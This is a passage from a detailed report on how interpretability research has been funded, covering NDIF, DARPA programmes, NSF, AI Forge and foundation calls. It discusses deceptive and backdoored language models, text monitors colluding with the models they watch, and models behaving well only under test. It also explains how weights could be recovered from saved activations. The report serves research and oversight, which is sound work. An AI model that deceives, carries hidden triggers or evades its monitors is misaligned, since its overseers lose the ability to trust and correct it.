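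Some projects use NDIF indirectly. *nnterp* (2025) describes a library built on NNsight that gives corresponding parts of 21 model families the same names, so researchers can run one experiment on many models without rewriting it. Its developers were still exploring how to run it through NDIF. ARBOR, a project Bau started to study models that reason at length before answering, also uses NDIF's tools. More than 30 people had taken part by the time Northeastern University published *Northeastern professor leads open collaborative project to understand AI reasoning models*. In that article, Bau complained that whenever a new model appears, several labs separately examine the same basic things. Shared servers reduce the cost of that duplication, and ARBOR's public discussions are meant to reduce how much of it occurs.

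### Funding in 2026

NSF was still promoting NDIF in 2026, when its *NAIRR at 2 years* featured the facility among the projects of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. Companies contribute some of NAIRR's resources, and NSF does not specify whose resources NDIF uses. If any came from a frontier lab, they would not count as outside funding under this report's definition.

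The political justification had changed by 2026. In 2024, NSF's programme director for NDIF linked the facility to the Biden administration's executive order on safe AI. In 2026, NSF described NAIRR as aligned with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and as a contribution to American leadership. A facility for inspecting models can serve either safety or American leadership, which may have helped NDIF.

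It is harder to establish how changes in NSF's budget affected NDIF. *NAIRR at 2 years* does not mention a cut to NDIF, but an anniversary article is an unlikely place to announce one. NSF still had money for this kind of project, since it was funding new research infrastructure, including $83 million for scientific data systems in July 2026, but this does not show that NDIF received its next instalment.

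At an even rate of spending, the $6.2 million NSF had obligated by August 2025 would last until about the end of January 2027. A delay in further instalments in 2026 would therefore be unlikely to close the facility that year, though it could stop the team from hiring. The agreement ends in April 2028. Servers cost money for as long as people use them, so keeping access free after that will require a renewal or a new funder.

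### Closed models

NDIF cannot inspect GPT, Claude or Gemini. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation and argue that companies could fix it by adopting NDIF's approach. A company would run the researcher's graph on its own servers and return only the requested values, so the weights would never leave those servers. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* also presents NNsight as a way to study a model without having its weights.

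It would be a good arrangement for outside researchers, and it is technically feasible, but protecting the weights would take more than keeping the file at home. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of input activations x by a table of weights W to give an output y = Wx. If x has d entries, a user who saves the inputs and outputs for d sufficiently different cases can put them side by side as the columns of two tables, X and Y, and calculate

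W = YX⁻¹

In a large model, d is in the thousands or tens of thousands, but each word in a prompt supplies another case, so a user could collect enough cases with a few long prompts. Rounding errors would make the result approximate, but that would do little to reassure a company that spent a fortune training the weights.

This is no problem for NDIF, since anyone can already download the weights of its models. A company would have to restrict what outsiders could save, perhaps to summaries such as the difference between two words' scores. NNsight can calculate such summaries on the server, which is enough for many patching experiments but not for training a sparse autoencoder and downloading it, or for reading weights directly, as Olah's 2021 requirements encouraged researchers to do. The company would also decide who got access and could withdraw it, so researchers would depend on the lab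 whose model they were checking.

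## Other government programmes that paid for interpretability

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, started its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in May 2017, seven years before NSF funded NDIF. The programme was scheduled to run until 2021. It paid 11 teams to build AI systems that could explain their decisions and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. *Science* reported in 2017 that DARPA was putting roughly $70 million into the programme. Only part of that paid for interpretability research, because DARPA wanted explanations that helped users and did not require them to come from a network's internals.

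### What DARPA wanted from an explanation

Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* gives two examples of the intended user: an intelligence analyst whose software recommends something for further investigation, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route. Neither needs to know what a particular neuron does. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) lists questions such a user might ask, including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

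DARPA considered three ways to make models explainable. Researchers could change how a deep network learns so that its features make more sense to people. They could use models with a clearer structure, such as decision trees. Or they could use black-box methods to infer an approximate explanation of a trained model, though this report does not count that as interpretability research.

In the tests, people did a task with an AI system. Each team was to compare four conditions: full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. The researchers would measure how satisfied users were, how well they did the task, whether they could predict what the system would do in a new situation, and whether they knew when to trust it.

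The prediction test is useful because people may like an explanation that is wrong. But an explanation can help users predict a system's behaviour without describing how the system works. One approach DARPA had in mind was to train a second network to write explanations of the first without identifying the features inside it. Good results from that approach would be little evidence that anyone understood the first network. Redwood's causal scrubbing, by contrast, measures how well an explanation fits the network but not whether it helps anyone.

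DARPA's 2021 retrospective on the programme concluded that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. However, explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and explanations that took too much effort to understand could make performance worse.

### Labelled neurons and sparse features

The defence contractor Raytheon BBN worked with MIT and two other universities on the XAI project that most resembles the early circuits research. The team matched individual neurons in an image network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Their system could then turn the neurons' activations into a sentence such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

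This is white-box work, and the wheel neuron in InceptionV1 would have suited it well. BBN mainly needed the neurons' labels, whereas the circuits researchers also studied the weights between neurons to learn how the network detects a car. Relying on labels alone can cause errors. If the neuron labelled "wheel" is polysemantic, meaning it also responds to unrelated features, the system may report wheels in an image of a forest that has none.

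Oregon State University's project anticipated sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each network that made decisions in a strategy game, the team trained another network to summarise the decisions in a sparse set of features. Experts then examined the features, whose meanings were unknown at first, and wrote descriptions of them. Researchers likewise train an SAE first and then try to label the features it found. This leaves some room for unexpected discoveries, which Olah wanted in 2021.

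A team at Charles River Analytics, another contractor, looked inside networks for concepts that users had already defined, then included or removed those concepts to measure their effect on the output. Like Redwood's experiments on GPT-2 small, this method provides causal evidence.

DARPA was therefore paying for several elements of mechanistic interpretability by 2018, although none of these three projects aimed to reverse engineer a network's algorithms. It would be a mistake to count all of XAI as interpretability funding, for the same reason that it would be a mistake to count all of Redwood's general support.

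### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, NSF published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for research on safe machine learning, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. It set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. The call offered $20 million in total, according to the forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, to be passed on to researchers. If that was the partners' whole contribution, NSF was to provide the other $15 million.

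NSF wanted systems that could cope with extreme events, and ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. The call covered transparency, so interpretability researchers could apply, but they had to compete with people working on robots, control systems and many other subjects.

In October 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million in awards. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that the money went to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. It described work on safety-aware learning algorithms and two approaches to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Those descriptions do not mention interpretability, so the narrow rule counts none of that work. The announced $20 million is an even worse guide to interpretability funding, because $9.1 million of it had not yet been awarded.

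Open Philanthropy's $5 million gave it the use of NSF's reviewers, its system for paying universities, and its standing with professors' departments, which it could not easily have bought alone. If NSF would not otherwise have funded similar research, which is uncertain, each philanthropic dollar also brought in three public ones. However, Open Philanthropy gave up much of its control over the research topic. Its own 2021 call had six interpretability recipients on a smaller total budget.

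### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The Trump administration included interpretability in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan's explanation, as quoted by Breaking Defense, was that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI difficult to use where lives are at stake. The administration recommended a DARPA-led programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA would run it with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing and standards. (AI control here means making systems reliably do what people intend, and adversarial robustness means making them hold up against deliberate attacks.)

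The resulting programme is called AI Forge. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop where eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on research challenges. DARPA published the challenges that June and asked universities what they could contribute. It suggested that projects might cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and that it would make several awards a year. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses.

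The Action Plan led to a programme with a budget for projects, but no awards have been published yet. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that a contractor runs for the programme, gave a maximum of $1.5 million for a 12-month project in the first round. In late August 2026 it listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The page for the second round, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, says a new schedule will be released on 23 October but names no recipients.

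When awards appear, they will be awkward to count because the programme uses the word "interpretability" broadly. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) defines it as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people. Of the five interpretability challenges in the first round, one is about finding the causes of failures without access to a model's internals, and another is about judging scientific results produced by AI systems that surpass human experts. The challenge closest to mechanistic work is about identifying which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. A project on any of these would pass the narrow rule if its description used the programme's heading.

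The companies help choose the challenges, much as Olah did in the 2021 call. They may also help with access, because DARPA promises university researchers the use of frontier-scale computing and models. But GovSignals tells applicants to estimate how many computing or model credits they need, which suggests ordinary paid cloud access to closed models. That would probably not give an interpretability team the models' activations.

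*AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, another DARPA programme, as combining machine learning with automated logical reasoning. DARPA wants CLARA's results to have "strong logical explainability". Most of the programme lies outside interpretability research because it aims to build new systems that people can check, not to explain the networks people already use.

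### The UK's Alignment Project

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for alignment research, including interpretability. The fund combines government, charitable and company money, and its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

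By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen about 60 projects. At most £21.4 million came from outside frontier AI labs, and the actual figure is lower because Anthropic also contributed. Interpretability is one of many subjects in the programme, so it probably received a small fraction of the total.

### How public grants differ from philanthropic ones

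Most of the delay in government funding comes before a call opens. Open Philanthropy made awards about six months after publishing its 2021 call. NSF took about eight months to announce its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, but the call followed a year of negotiation. Gunning (2016) briefed bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* nine months before the XAI programme began. For AI Forge, nearly 11 months passed between the Action Plan and the request for information, which offered no grants.

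A small foundation or a regrantor can skip most of this process. Conmy's $52,000 grant paid for six months of research, which is less time than AI Forge took to reach universities. The wait is easier to justify when a public programme pays for something large, such as NDIF.

Overheads also affect how much research a grant buys. AI Forge's first-round limit of $1.5 million included them. If a university adds overhead at a rate r to all of a project's direct costs, and the limit is B, the amount left for direct costs is

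B / (1 + r)

At an overhead rate of 50%, which is not unusual for federal research at American universities, a $1.5 million award leaves $1 million for the project. At the 10% limit in Open Philanthropy's draft application form, it would leave $1.36 million. The difference could pay a postdoctoral researcher for several years. AI Forge partly offsets this by not counting cloud computing towards the $1.5 million. For a project on a large model, the computing could be worth more than the money lost to overhead. The university may also need the overhead to pay for laboratories and accountants, whoever funds the research.

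The two kinds of funder differ most in eligibility. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call was open to anyone, but AI Forge accepts proposals only from American universities and military academies. The lead researcher must also be a US citizen or permanent resident. Three of the six interpretability recipients on the 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's list (Grosse, Belilovsky and Belinkov) worked in Canada or Israel, so none of them could have led an AI Forge project from there. Foreign researchers can join an AI Forge team in other roles, but each must submit identity documents and a written justification.

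AI Forge also accepts only one proposal per university in each round. A university with four good interpretability groups has to choose among them and its researchers in control and robustness. DARPA wanted a single response from each institution even at the information stage. The University of Colorado's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* gave academics until 16 June to contribute to a response due on 22 June. Such limits favour universities whose administrators can move quickly, and may hurt the strongest departments most, since they have the most proposals to discard.

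DARPA expects AI Forge researchers to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, so anyone can reuse it. This gives the public more than Open Philanthropy's terms guaranteed in 2021.

Public money is also exposed to politics and annual budgets, especially when an agency commits it in instalments, as NSF does for NDIF. AI Forge awards last only a year, and DARPA plans to update the research challenges every six months. Interpretability went from five challenges in the first round to two in the second, partly because DARPA moved the evaluation of AI-produced science to a new heading. A doctoral student with a four-year project would need several awards in a row, each under different priorities.

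Foundation money does not depend on Congress, but the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund showed that foundation staff can change their minds just as quickly. A university group with both public and philanthropic money, like Bau's, is safer than one that relies on a single source. Getting both is easier in the United States than in most countries, and much easier for a professor than for someone working alone.

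## What the 2025 and 2026 calls ask applicants to show

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy published a call for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on it, more than twice what it had awarded under the 2021 call. A year later, Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, opened a smaller call devoted to interpretability. Both funders asked applicants to compare methods that use a model's internals with the best methods that do not, which Olah had not required in 2021.

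### How the 2025 call worked

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas it was most eager to fund and set a high bar for three. Only one of the seven areas in the model transparency group, applications of white-box techniques, has a star. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

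Applying initially took less work than in 2021, because researchers sent a 300-word expression of interest instead of a proposal of two to five pages. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and invite the strongest applicants to submit more. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for a single project, a new professor's laboratory, general support for a nonprofit, or access to commercial models. The deadline was 15 April, but the form stayed open until 15 July for applicants whom Open Philanthropy had asked to revise and resubmit, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2025).

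Open Philanthropy admitted that the list was biased towards subjects its grant evaluators knew. Some of its staff know interpretability well. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* lists Max Nadeau, who has done interpretability research, and Jake Mendel, a former research scientist at Apollo, as programme officers for technical AI safety. With such staff, the funder has less need to ask a lab employee what a good project looks like, as Open Philanthropy did in 2021.

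### The comparison with black-box methods

In the starred area, Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to use partial knowledge of a model for practical tasks, such as steering its behaviour, getting it to show its full abilities in a test, finding inputs that make it misbehave, or removing dangerous knowledge. People had found few cases where interpretability worked better than black-box methods for such tasks.

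Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) required applicants, as a condition of eligibility, to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available for their task. For example, someone steering a model by changing its activations should also try writing a better prompt and, where appropriate, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). A white-box method did not have to outperform black-box methods on its own, because combining the two might work better than either.

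One study that Open Philanthropy cites for this rule is by Wu and Hilton, who worked on estimating how often a model will do something very rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in a million of the prompts it is likely to receive. Testers who draw prompts at random need about a million of them to expect a single case. With importance sampling, they draw prompts from a different distribution, in which dangerous answers are common, and then correct for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of prompt x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the altered sample, the estimate from n prompts is

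P ≈ (1/n) Σ p(x)/q(x)

where the sum includes only the prompts that produced a dangerous answer. If 10,000 prompts produce 100 dangerous answers, and each of those prompts was 10,000 times as likely in the altered sample as in normal use, the estimate is one in a million.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the pattern of a model's activations to estimate how often they would lead to the rare answer. It may not require finding a prompt that triggers that answer. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling, which Open Philanthropy classes as a black-box technique, gave better results than activation extrapolation.

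Despite this result, Open Philanthropy also starred the estimation of rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, and it was more interested in improving activation extrapolation than importance sampling. It reasoned that importance sampling depends on finding the bad behaviour often enough to count it, which may be impossible when the behaviour is extremely rare or has complicated triggers. It also preferred test cases where brute-force sampling could reveal the right answer, so that researchers could check both methods.

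Open Philanthropy also accepted that research in the applications area might fail. It expected existing interpretability methods to fall short of many of the goals it listed, and invited research into why. The rule therefore required applicants to compare their methods fairly with alternatives, but not to promise that their methods would perform better.

### Probes as monitors

Activation monitoring means running a probe on a model's activations while it works, to detect when it is about to state a falsehood or write insecure code. A probe might do this better than a monitor that reads the model's text if that monitor is a weaker model or is colluding with the model it watches. But Open Philanthropy knew of no case in which probes had proved useful for realistic oversight.

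The right baseline for a probe depends on how much labelled data researchers have. If they have plenty of examples for training the probe, they should compare the probe with the same model fine-tuned to classify those examples. If labels are scarce, a model that has only been prompted with a description of what to look for may be a fairer comparison.

A probe that does worse in this comparison can still be useful alongside the other monitor. Suppose a classifier that reads text misses 10% of bad actions and a probe misses 30%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 3% of bad actions. In practice their errors are probably related, since some cases are hard for any monitor. Using two monitors also produces more false alarms.

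Open Philanthropy was especially interested in a lie detector for language models, and wanted probes that still worked on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Olah's 2021 requirements had disadvantaged such projects, but by 2025 looking for one known danger was an accepted aim.

### Research without a practical test

The areas on features, toy models and benchmarks are closer to basic science, and Open Philanthropy did not require work in any of them to outperform black-box methods.

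Open Philanthropy considered sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a significant breakthrough in finding features, but wanted researchers to question the assumptions behind them. One assumption is that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, so that the activations are roughly a sum of such directions. There is some evidence of more complicated representations. Another is that each feature is usually absent, which can't be true of a word's position in the text because every word has one. Applicants had to say which weakness of SAEs they would address. They could also try to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations, as Apollo Research had done with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD).

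A powerful probe can also find a feature that the network does not represent, because the probe computes it. Open Philanthropy suggested retraining the probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it does nearly as well, its success with the real labels is poor evidence about the network.

A toy model is a simplified network that shares some feature of a large one. Applicants could propose using one to investigate something puzzling in language models, if they named the puzzle and explained why it mattered. They could also propose to reverse engineer a toy network completely, if doing so was likely to teach them something new. Open Philanthropy's suggestions included small networks that update probabilities as they read a sequence. This part of the call is the closest to Olah's ambition of understanding one whole network, but he wanted it to be a standard network, whereas Open Philanthropy only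 preferred toy models with some connection to language models.

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks because researchers disagreed about how to measure progress and about what evidence is needed to support a claim about a network's internals. One kind of benchmark is a set of networks built to carry out known algorithms, which researchers then try to recover. These networks are hard to make realistic. If each step of the algorithm is in a separate component, the benchmark favors methods that assume this separation, and those methods may fail on a real network that mixes several computations in one component. Open Philanthropy therefore preferred to let training determine as much of the structure as possible.

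Open Philanthropy put a dagger beside more transparent architectures, meaning new designs for language models that are easier to interpret. It wrote that the subject had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and said it might lack the expertise to recognise a good proposal, though it had already funded Tamkin's project on the subject at FAR.AI. Applicants had to plan to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small open model with 70 million weights, and to test whether it was easier to interpret than ordinary language models. Describing part of a network in words would not count as progress by itself, since even multiplying two tables of numbers can be described in words.

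The remaining area in the group was training small models to do more of their reasoning in text, which is more about reading a model's output than its internals.

### Schmidt Sciences' pilot

In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences asked for interpretability methods for detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models. It wanted these methods to outperform baselines that do not use a model's weights. Grants were to range from $300,000 to $1 million and last one to three years.

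Individuals and institutions anywhere in the world could apply. Indirect costs could not exceed 10%, the same limit as in the draft application form for the 2021 call. Researchers could ask for computing funds or time on Schmidt's own machines. Schmidt also offered help from software engineers and credits for frontier companies' models, which would be useful for black-box baselines. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) announced the programme to the university's scientists on 25 March, two months before the 26 May deadline.

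Schmidt Sciences counted a model's behaviour as deceptive when its words or actions conflict with its own internal representation of the truth or of the best thing to do. That covers plain falsehoods, false confidence, selective omissions, flattery at the expense of truth, and tampering with evidence. It does not cover wrong answers that result from ignorance.

This definition suits interpretability researchers, since the difference between a lie and a mistake depends on what is inside the model. It also makes their results hard to check. To score a detector, they need examples they already know are deceptive, which requires another way to establish what the model represents. They could ask a model a factual question in a neutral setting, ask it again when it has a reason to lie, and count a changed answer as deception, but the answer might have changed because the new setting confused the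 model.

In 2026, Schmidt described supervised probes as the best existing method for detection, although the technique had fitted badly with Open Philanthropy's requirements in 2021. Schmidt acknowledged that nobody yet had a detector for every kind of deception or a reliable way to make a model completely truthful.

For correcting deception, Schmidt was particularly interested in methods that beat prompting and ordinary fine-tuning without unintended side effects. Like Open Philanthropy, it would consider negative results, including studies showing where black-box fine-tuning consistently outperforms interpretability-based steering. It would also support applications, such as a display that shows users how truthful a model is being.

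The pilot's scope was otherwise narrow. Schmidt excluded work on SAE training objectives (the quantities to be minimised in training) unless researchers tested the effect on monitoring or steering. It also excluded general auditing techniques, resistance to attacks, and ways to bring out a model's full abilities, unless researchers explicitly assessed how these helped address deception. Open Philanthropy had asked for some of this excluded work in its preferred area on model internals. Excluding general auditing is more striking, because auditing was Olah's main reason in 2021 for wanting readable networks.

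If the pilot produced signs of meaningful progress, Schmidt said, it might "unlock a significantly larger investment".

### Schmidt's larger call for trustworthy AI

Schmidt Sciences offered more money for a wider range of subjects through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. The call had a deadline of 17 May and two funding levels: up to $1 million, and $1 million to $5 million or more (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). Schmidt was most interested in ambitious proposals at the higher level and preferred collaborations between several research groups.

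Interpretability is one approach among many in this programme, but the agenda includes some of the field's basic questions. Schmidt Sciences wanted to know how training shapes a model's internal representations, when models behave as if they represent beliefs and goals, and whether researchers can detect from a model's internals that it has learned a convenient substitute for the intended goal, such as winning users' approval instead of helping them. It also asked when intervening on features or circuits has advantages over training a model's behaviour.

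Schmidt Sciences published a list of common reasons for rejection. Some applicants proposed a benchmark or tool without a good argument that it measured what they claimed. Others promised to "explore" a subject instead of describing experiments and baselines, or did not explain what anyone would learn if the project failed. A basic science project could meet these standards without showing any practical gain.

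### A better sparse autoencoder, judged three times

The differences between the calls are easier to see with an example. An SAE turns a model's activations, a, into a longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

f = max(0, Ea + b)

â = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are constants, and â is the rebuilt version of a. In a common design, training adjusts all four to minimise

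|a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The other term penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily. The penalty is meant to keep the number of active features small, but it also grows with how strongly they activate, so training makes the SAE underestimate strong features.

Suppose a professor asks for $600,000 over two years to replace the sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with one that depends only on how many features are active. She expects a smaller reconstruction error for the same number of features. She will test the new SAE on an open language model and publish the code.

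In 2021 she would have had a good chance. Splitting polysemantic neurons into single meanings was one of the three lines of research Olah proposed, an SAE can find features nobody expected, and the model is standard. But an SAE describes activations, while the aim was to map parameters to algorithms. She would have needed to explain how her features would help someone understand the weights, though not to compare the SAE with a good prompt.

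Under the 2025 call, the proposal is eligible if she presents the underestimated features as a specific weakness of existing SAEs. But Open Philanthropy said that many people were already modifying SAEs and that it was more likely to fund substantial departures from existing techniques. It also warned against small changes that only improve an established score, and her plan fits that description. She could improve her chances by looking for features that SAEs miss because they are almost always present. She could also apply in the starred area and use the new SAE to steer a model, but according to Open Philanthropy's summary, Durmus and colleagues steered a model with SAE features to reduce bias and did no better than with prompts.

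Schmidt's pilot would exclude the proposal as it stands. To bring it within scope, she could use the old and new SAEs to detect deception and compare both with a second model that reads only the conversation. If, at the same false-alarm rate, the old SAE caught 80% of deceptive answers, the new one 85% and the second model 90%, she would have a publishable improvement to the SAE but not the kind of tool Schmidt Sciences is looking for. She should also include a simple probe on the raw activations. If it caught 88%, the SAE would be unnecessary even for someone with access to the weights.

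| | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | Up to $1 million | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | $300,000 to $1 million |
| Length of project | Up to 2 years | Usually 6 months to 2 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Main aim for interpretability | Full mechanistic understanding | Depends on the area | Detecting and correcting deception |
| Comparison with black-box methods | Not one of the six requirements | Required for applications of white-box techniques | Methods should win it |
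| The professor's SAE | Probably competitive | Eligible but weak | Out of scope without a test on monitoring or steering |

### Practical gains and basic science

The best argument for demanding practical gains is that researchers can be wrong about how well they understand a network. They can find a feature, give it a convincing name and show that it affects the model's output without learning anything that makes the model safer. Comparing their method with a good baseline is a more reliable test. Redwood tried such comparisons only after about a year of interpretability work, and a rule like Open Philanthropy's would have prompted it to try them at the start.

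If a well-written prompt corrects a model's behaviour as well as a team of researchers with an SAE does, a company will use the prompt because it costs less, and a funder that cares mainly about safety should probably spend its money elsewhere.

The objection to such a rule is that it would leave basic science short of money. The curve researchers would have failed it because nobody needed a better curve detector. Open Philanthropy conceded that fundamental research in any field often takes years or even decades to produce useful techniques, though it thought there might still be enough time for such research to matter. It also argued that many existing safety techniques would probably stop working on AI systems far more capable than people, and that replacing them seemed to require fundamental research.

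A comparison on present models may also understate the safety value of white-box methods. Black-box methods do well when a model behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere. Many safety researchers worry about a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. White-box methods would be most valuable in that situation, but they could do worse than black-box methods in every comparison made before it arises.

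Researchers can partly get around this by creating the situation deliberately. In another starred area, Open Philanthropy asked for work on models secretly trained to misbehave in response to certain inputs, and was most interested in methods that detect those inputs while the model is running. A white-box method passes a practical test if it catches a planted deception that black-box methods cannot. However, a model that developed deceptive aims on its own might look different inside.

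How much the rule harms basic science depends on what else the funder supports. The complaint is weak when applied to the 2025 call as a whole, because Open Philanthropy required the comparison only for projects with a practical purpose and, in the same document, asked for toy models and new ways of finding features. It is stronger when applied to Schmidt's pilot, though Schmidt's larger programme was open to basic questions at the same time.

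The pilot's promise of more money is a bigger concern than its narrow scope. Within three years, researchers could plausibly find out whether probes catch more lies than a model that reads text, but they are much less likely to find out whether reverse engineering networks will eventually prove useful. If Schmidt expands its funding based on the pilot, it will have hardly any evidence about methods that take longer to produce results, despite having good evidence about quick ones.

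A funder that expects powerful AI systems within a few years has less reason to pay for research that might take decades. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reports now expecting such systems sooner, and describes a team that plans specifically for their arrival within a few years. According to the same post, most of the organisation's work is worth doing even if they take longer. A funder could reasonably keep some money for slow research in case its forecast is wrong.

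### Awards and later calls

The results of both calls are unclear. For the 2025 call, no total or list of recipients is readily available, so there is no figure for interpretability. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million but could have spent more or less. One award, $1.1 million to Redwood for related projects, is clearly connected to the call, but its description does not mention interpretability.

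If Open Philanthropy had divided $40 million equally among the 21 areas, the six in the transparency group that deal with model internals would have received about $11 million, more than twice the estimate for interpretability under the 2021 call. This is a very rough guide, because six of the eight starred areas were about adversarial testing and misbehaviour, and the evaluators may have spent more there, though some projects in those areas also use white-box methods.

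The call probably made up less than half of the funder's technical grants that year. MATS says the Technical AI Safety team granted more than $150 million in 2025, so $40 million would be at most 27% of the total.

Schmidt planned to notify applicants to both calls of the results in summer 2026, but the pilot's recipients and total are not readily available either. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders for people seeking grants, estimates that Schmidt will give about $20 million to AI safety in 2026. It notes that Schmidt has not published the total for its "previous 2026 RFP" but does not specify which call that is. For 2025 it lists $10 million in 27 grants, an average of about $370,000, which is near the bottom of the pilot's range. None of these figures is for interpretability alone.

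Neither funder seems to have opened another call aimed at interpretability since the pilot. Coefficient Giving has run a call in a different field, AI governance, which included technical methods that make governance more effective. Further technical calls may follow, since MATS lists writing a section of a future call as a possible task for fellows who join the grantmaking team.

Coefficient Giving is currently putting more effort into finding and creating projects itself. In 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which looks for people who could found ambitious AI safety organisations. It also reports taking 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Applicants to the 2025 call could have waited 12 days for a reply to a 300-word expression of interest.

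## When the money arrived relative to the field's growth

OpenAI researchers introduced circuits in March 2020, and Open Philanthropy made its first awards naming interpretability in April 2022. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of funding and publications posted on LessWrong, found that about nine tenths of the field's preprints from 2020 to 2025 came out in 2022 or later. The awards therefore came before most of the growth, but the field was already growing, so these dates alone cannot show whether the money caused the growth.

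### Funding by year

The table assigns each grant to the year it was awarded and gives amounts in millions of dollars. The first three columns apply the narrow, middle and wide counting rules, which respectively include none, an estimated share and all of Redwood Research's general support. The last column estimates how much money reached interpretability research. It includes only $4.5 million of the $16.6 million from the 2021 call and part of Apollo Research's money.

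| Year | Narrow | Middle | Wide | Estimate for interpretability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 17.2 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 8.3 |
| 2023 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 2025 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2026 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Undated | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| **Total** | **28.4** | **33.9** | **53.8** | **19.4** |

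(Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. A zero means that no qualifying grant has turned up, so small early ones may be missing.)

The table omits two items that could change the yearly totals. The first is $23.6 million for the training programme MATS, left out because the record failed a source check. Including it would raise the 2025 total from $0.8 million to $24.4 million under all three rules, moving 2025 from one of the lowest years to one of the two highest. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also lists $6.6 million for Redwood in July 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. Some FTX grantees had to return their money, and it is unclear whether Redwood did. Including the grant would raise the wide figure for 2022 to $34.5 million.

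Two large public awards don't fit in any of the table's columns. Including the National Science Foundation's $9 million for NDIF, the shared facility for inspecting models, would raise the 2024 estimate to $12.6 million. DARPA's Explainable AI programme cost roughly $70 million between 2017 and 2021, and three of its 12 teams clearly looked inside networks. If all the teams received equal shares, those three had about $17.5 million, nearly as much as the last column's total. This is a generous estimate of their funding for interpretability, since they also had to test their explanations on users. Still, DARPA may have been the largest outside funder of such work before 2021, although the table shows zeros for those years.

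The figures for 2025 and 2026 are the least reliable because funders publish grants late or not at all. Open Philanthropy was still revising its total for the 2021 call almost two years after the awards. The table also omits awards from Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and Schmidt Sciences' 2026 pilot because they are not readily available. The small figures for these years are therefore poor evidence that the money ran out.

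These totals are far above the $1.04 million that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts as interpretability grants. From that lower figure, it concludes that the ratio of research attention to funding was 37 times the average for AI safety topics. Much of the difference in totals comes from how grants are classified. For example, it discusses Redwood's grants under AI control (keeping AI systems in check even if they try to misbehave), which Redwood took up later. Replacing $1.04 million with $19.4 million would cut the ratio from 37 to about 2. Even that figure is doubtful, because a fuller search would probably find more grants for the other topics too.

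### The size of the field by year

There is no good count of mechanistic interpretability papers for 2017 to 2019, when few people used the term, but there are three for later years.

| Year | Preprints | Conference papers | Workshop submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | – | – |
| 2021 | 69 | – | – |
| 2022 | 81 | – | – |
| 2023 | 125 | 13 | – |
| 2024 | 257 | 27 | 143 |
| 2025 | 657 | 100 | 320 |
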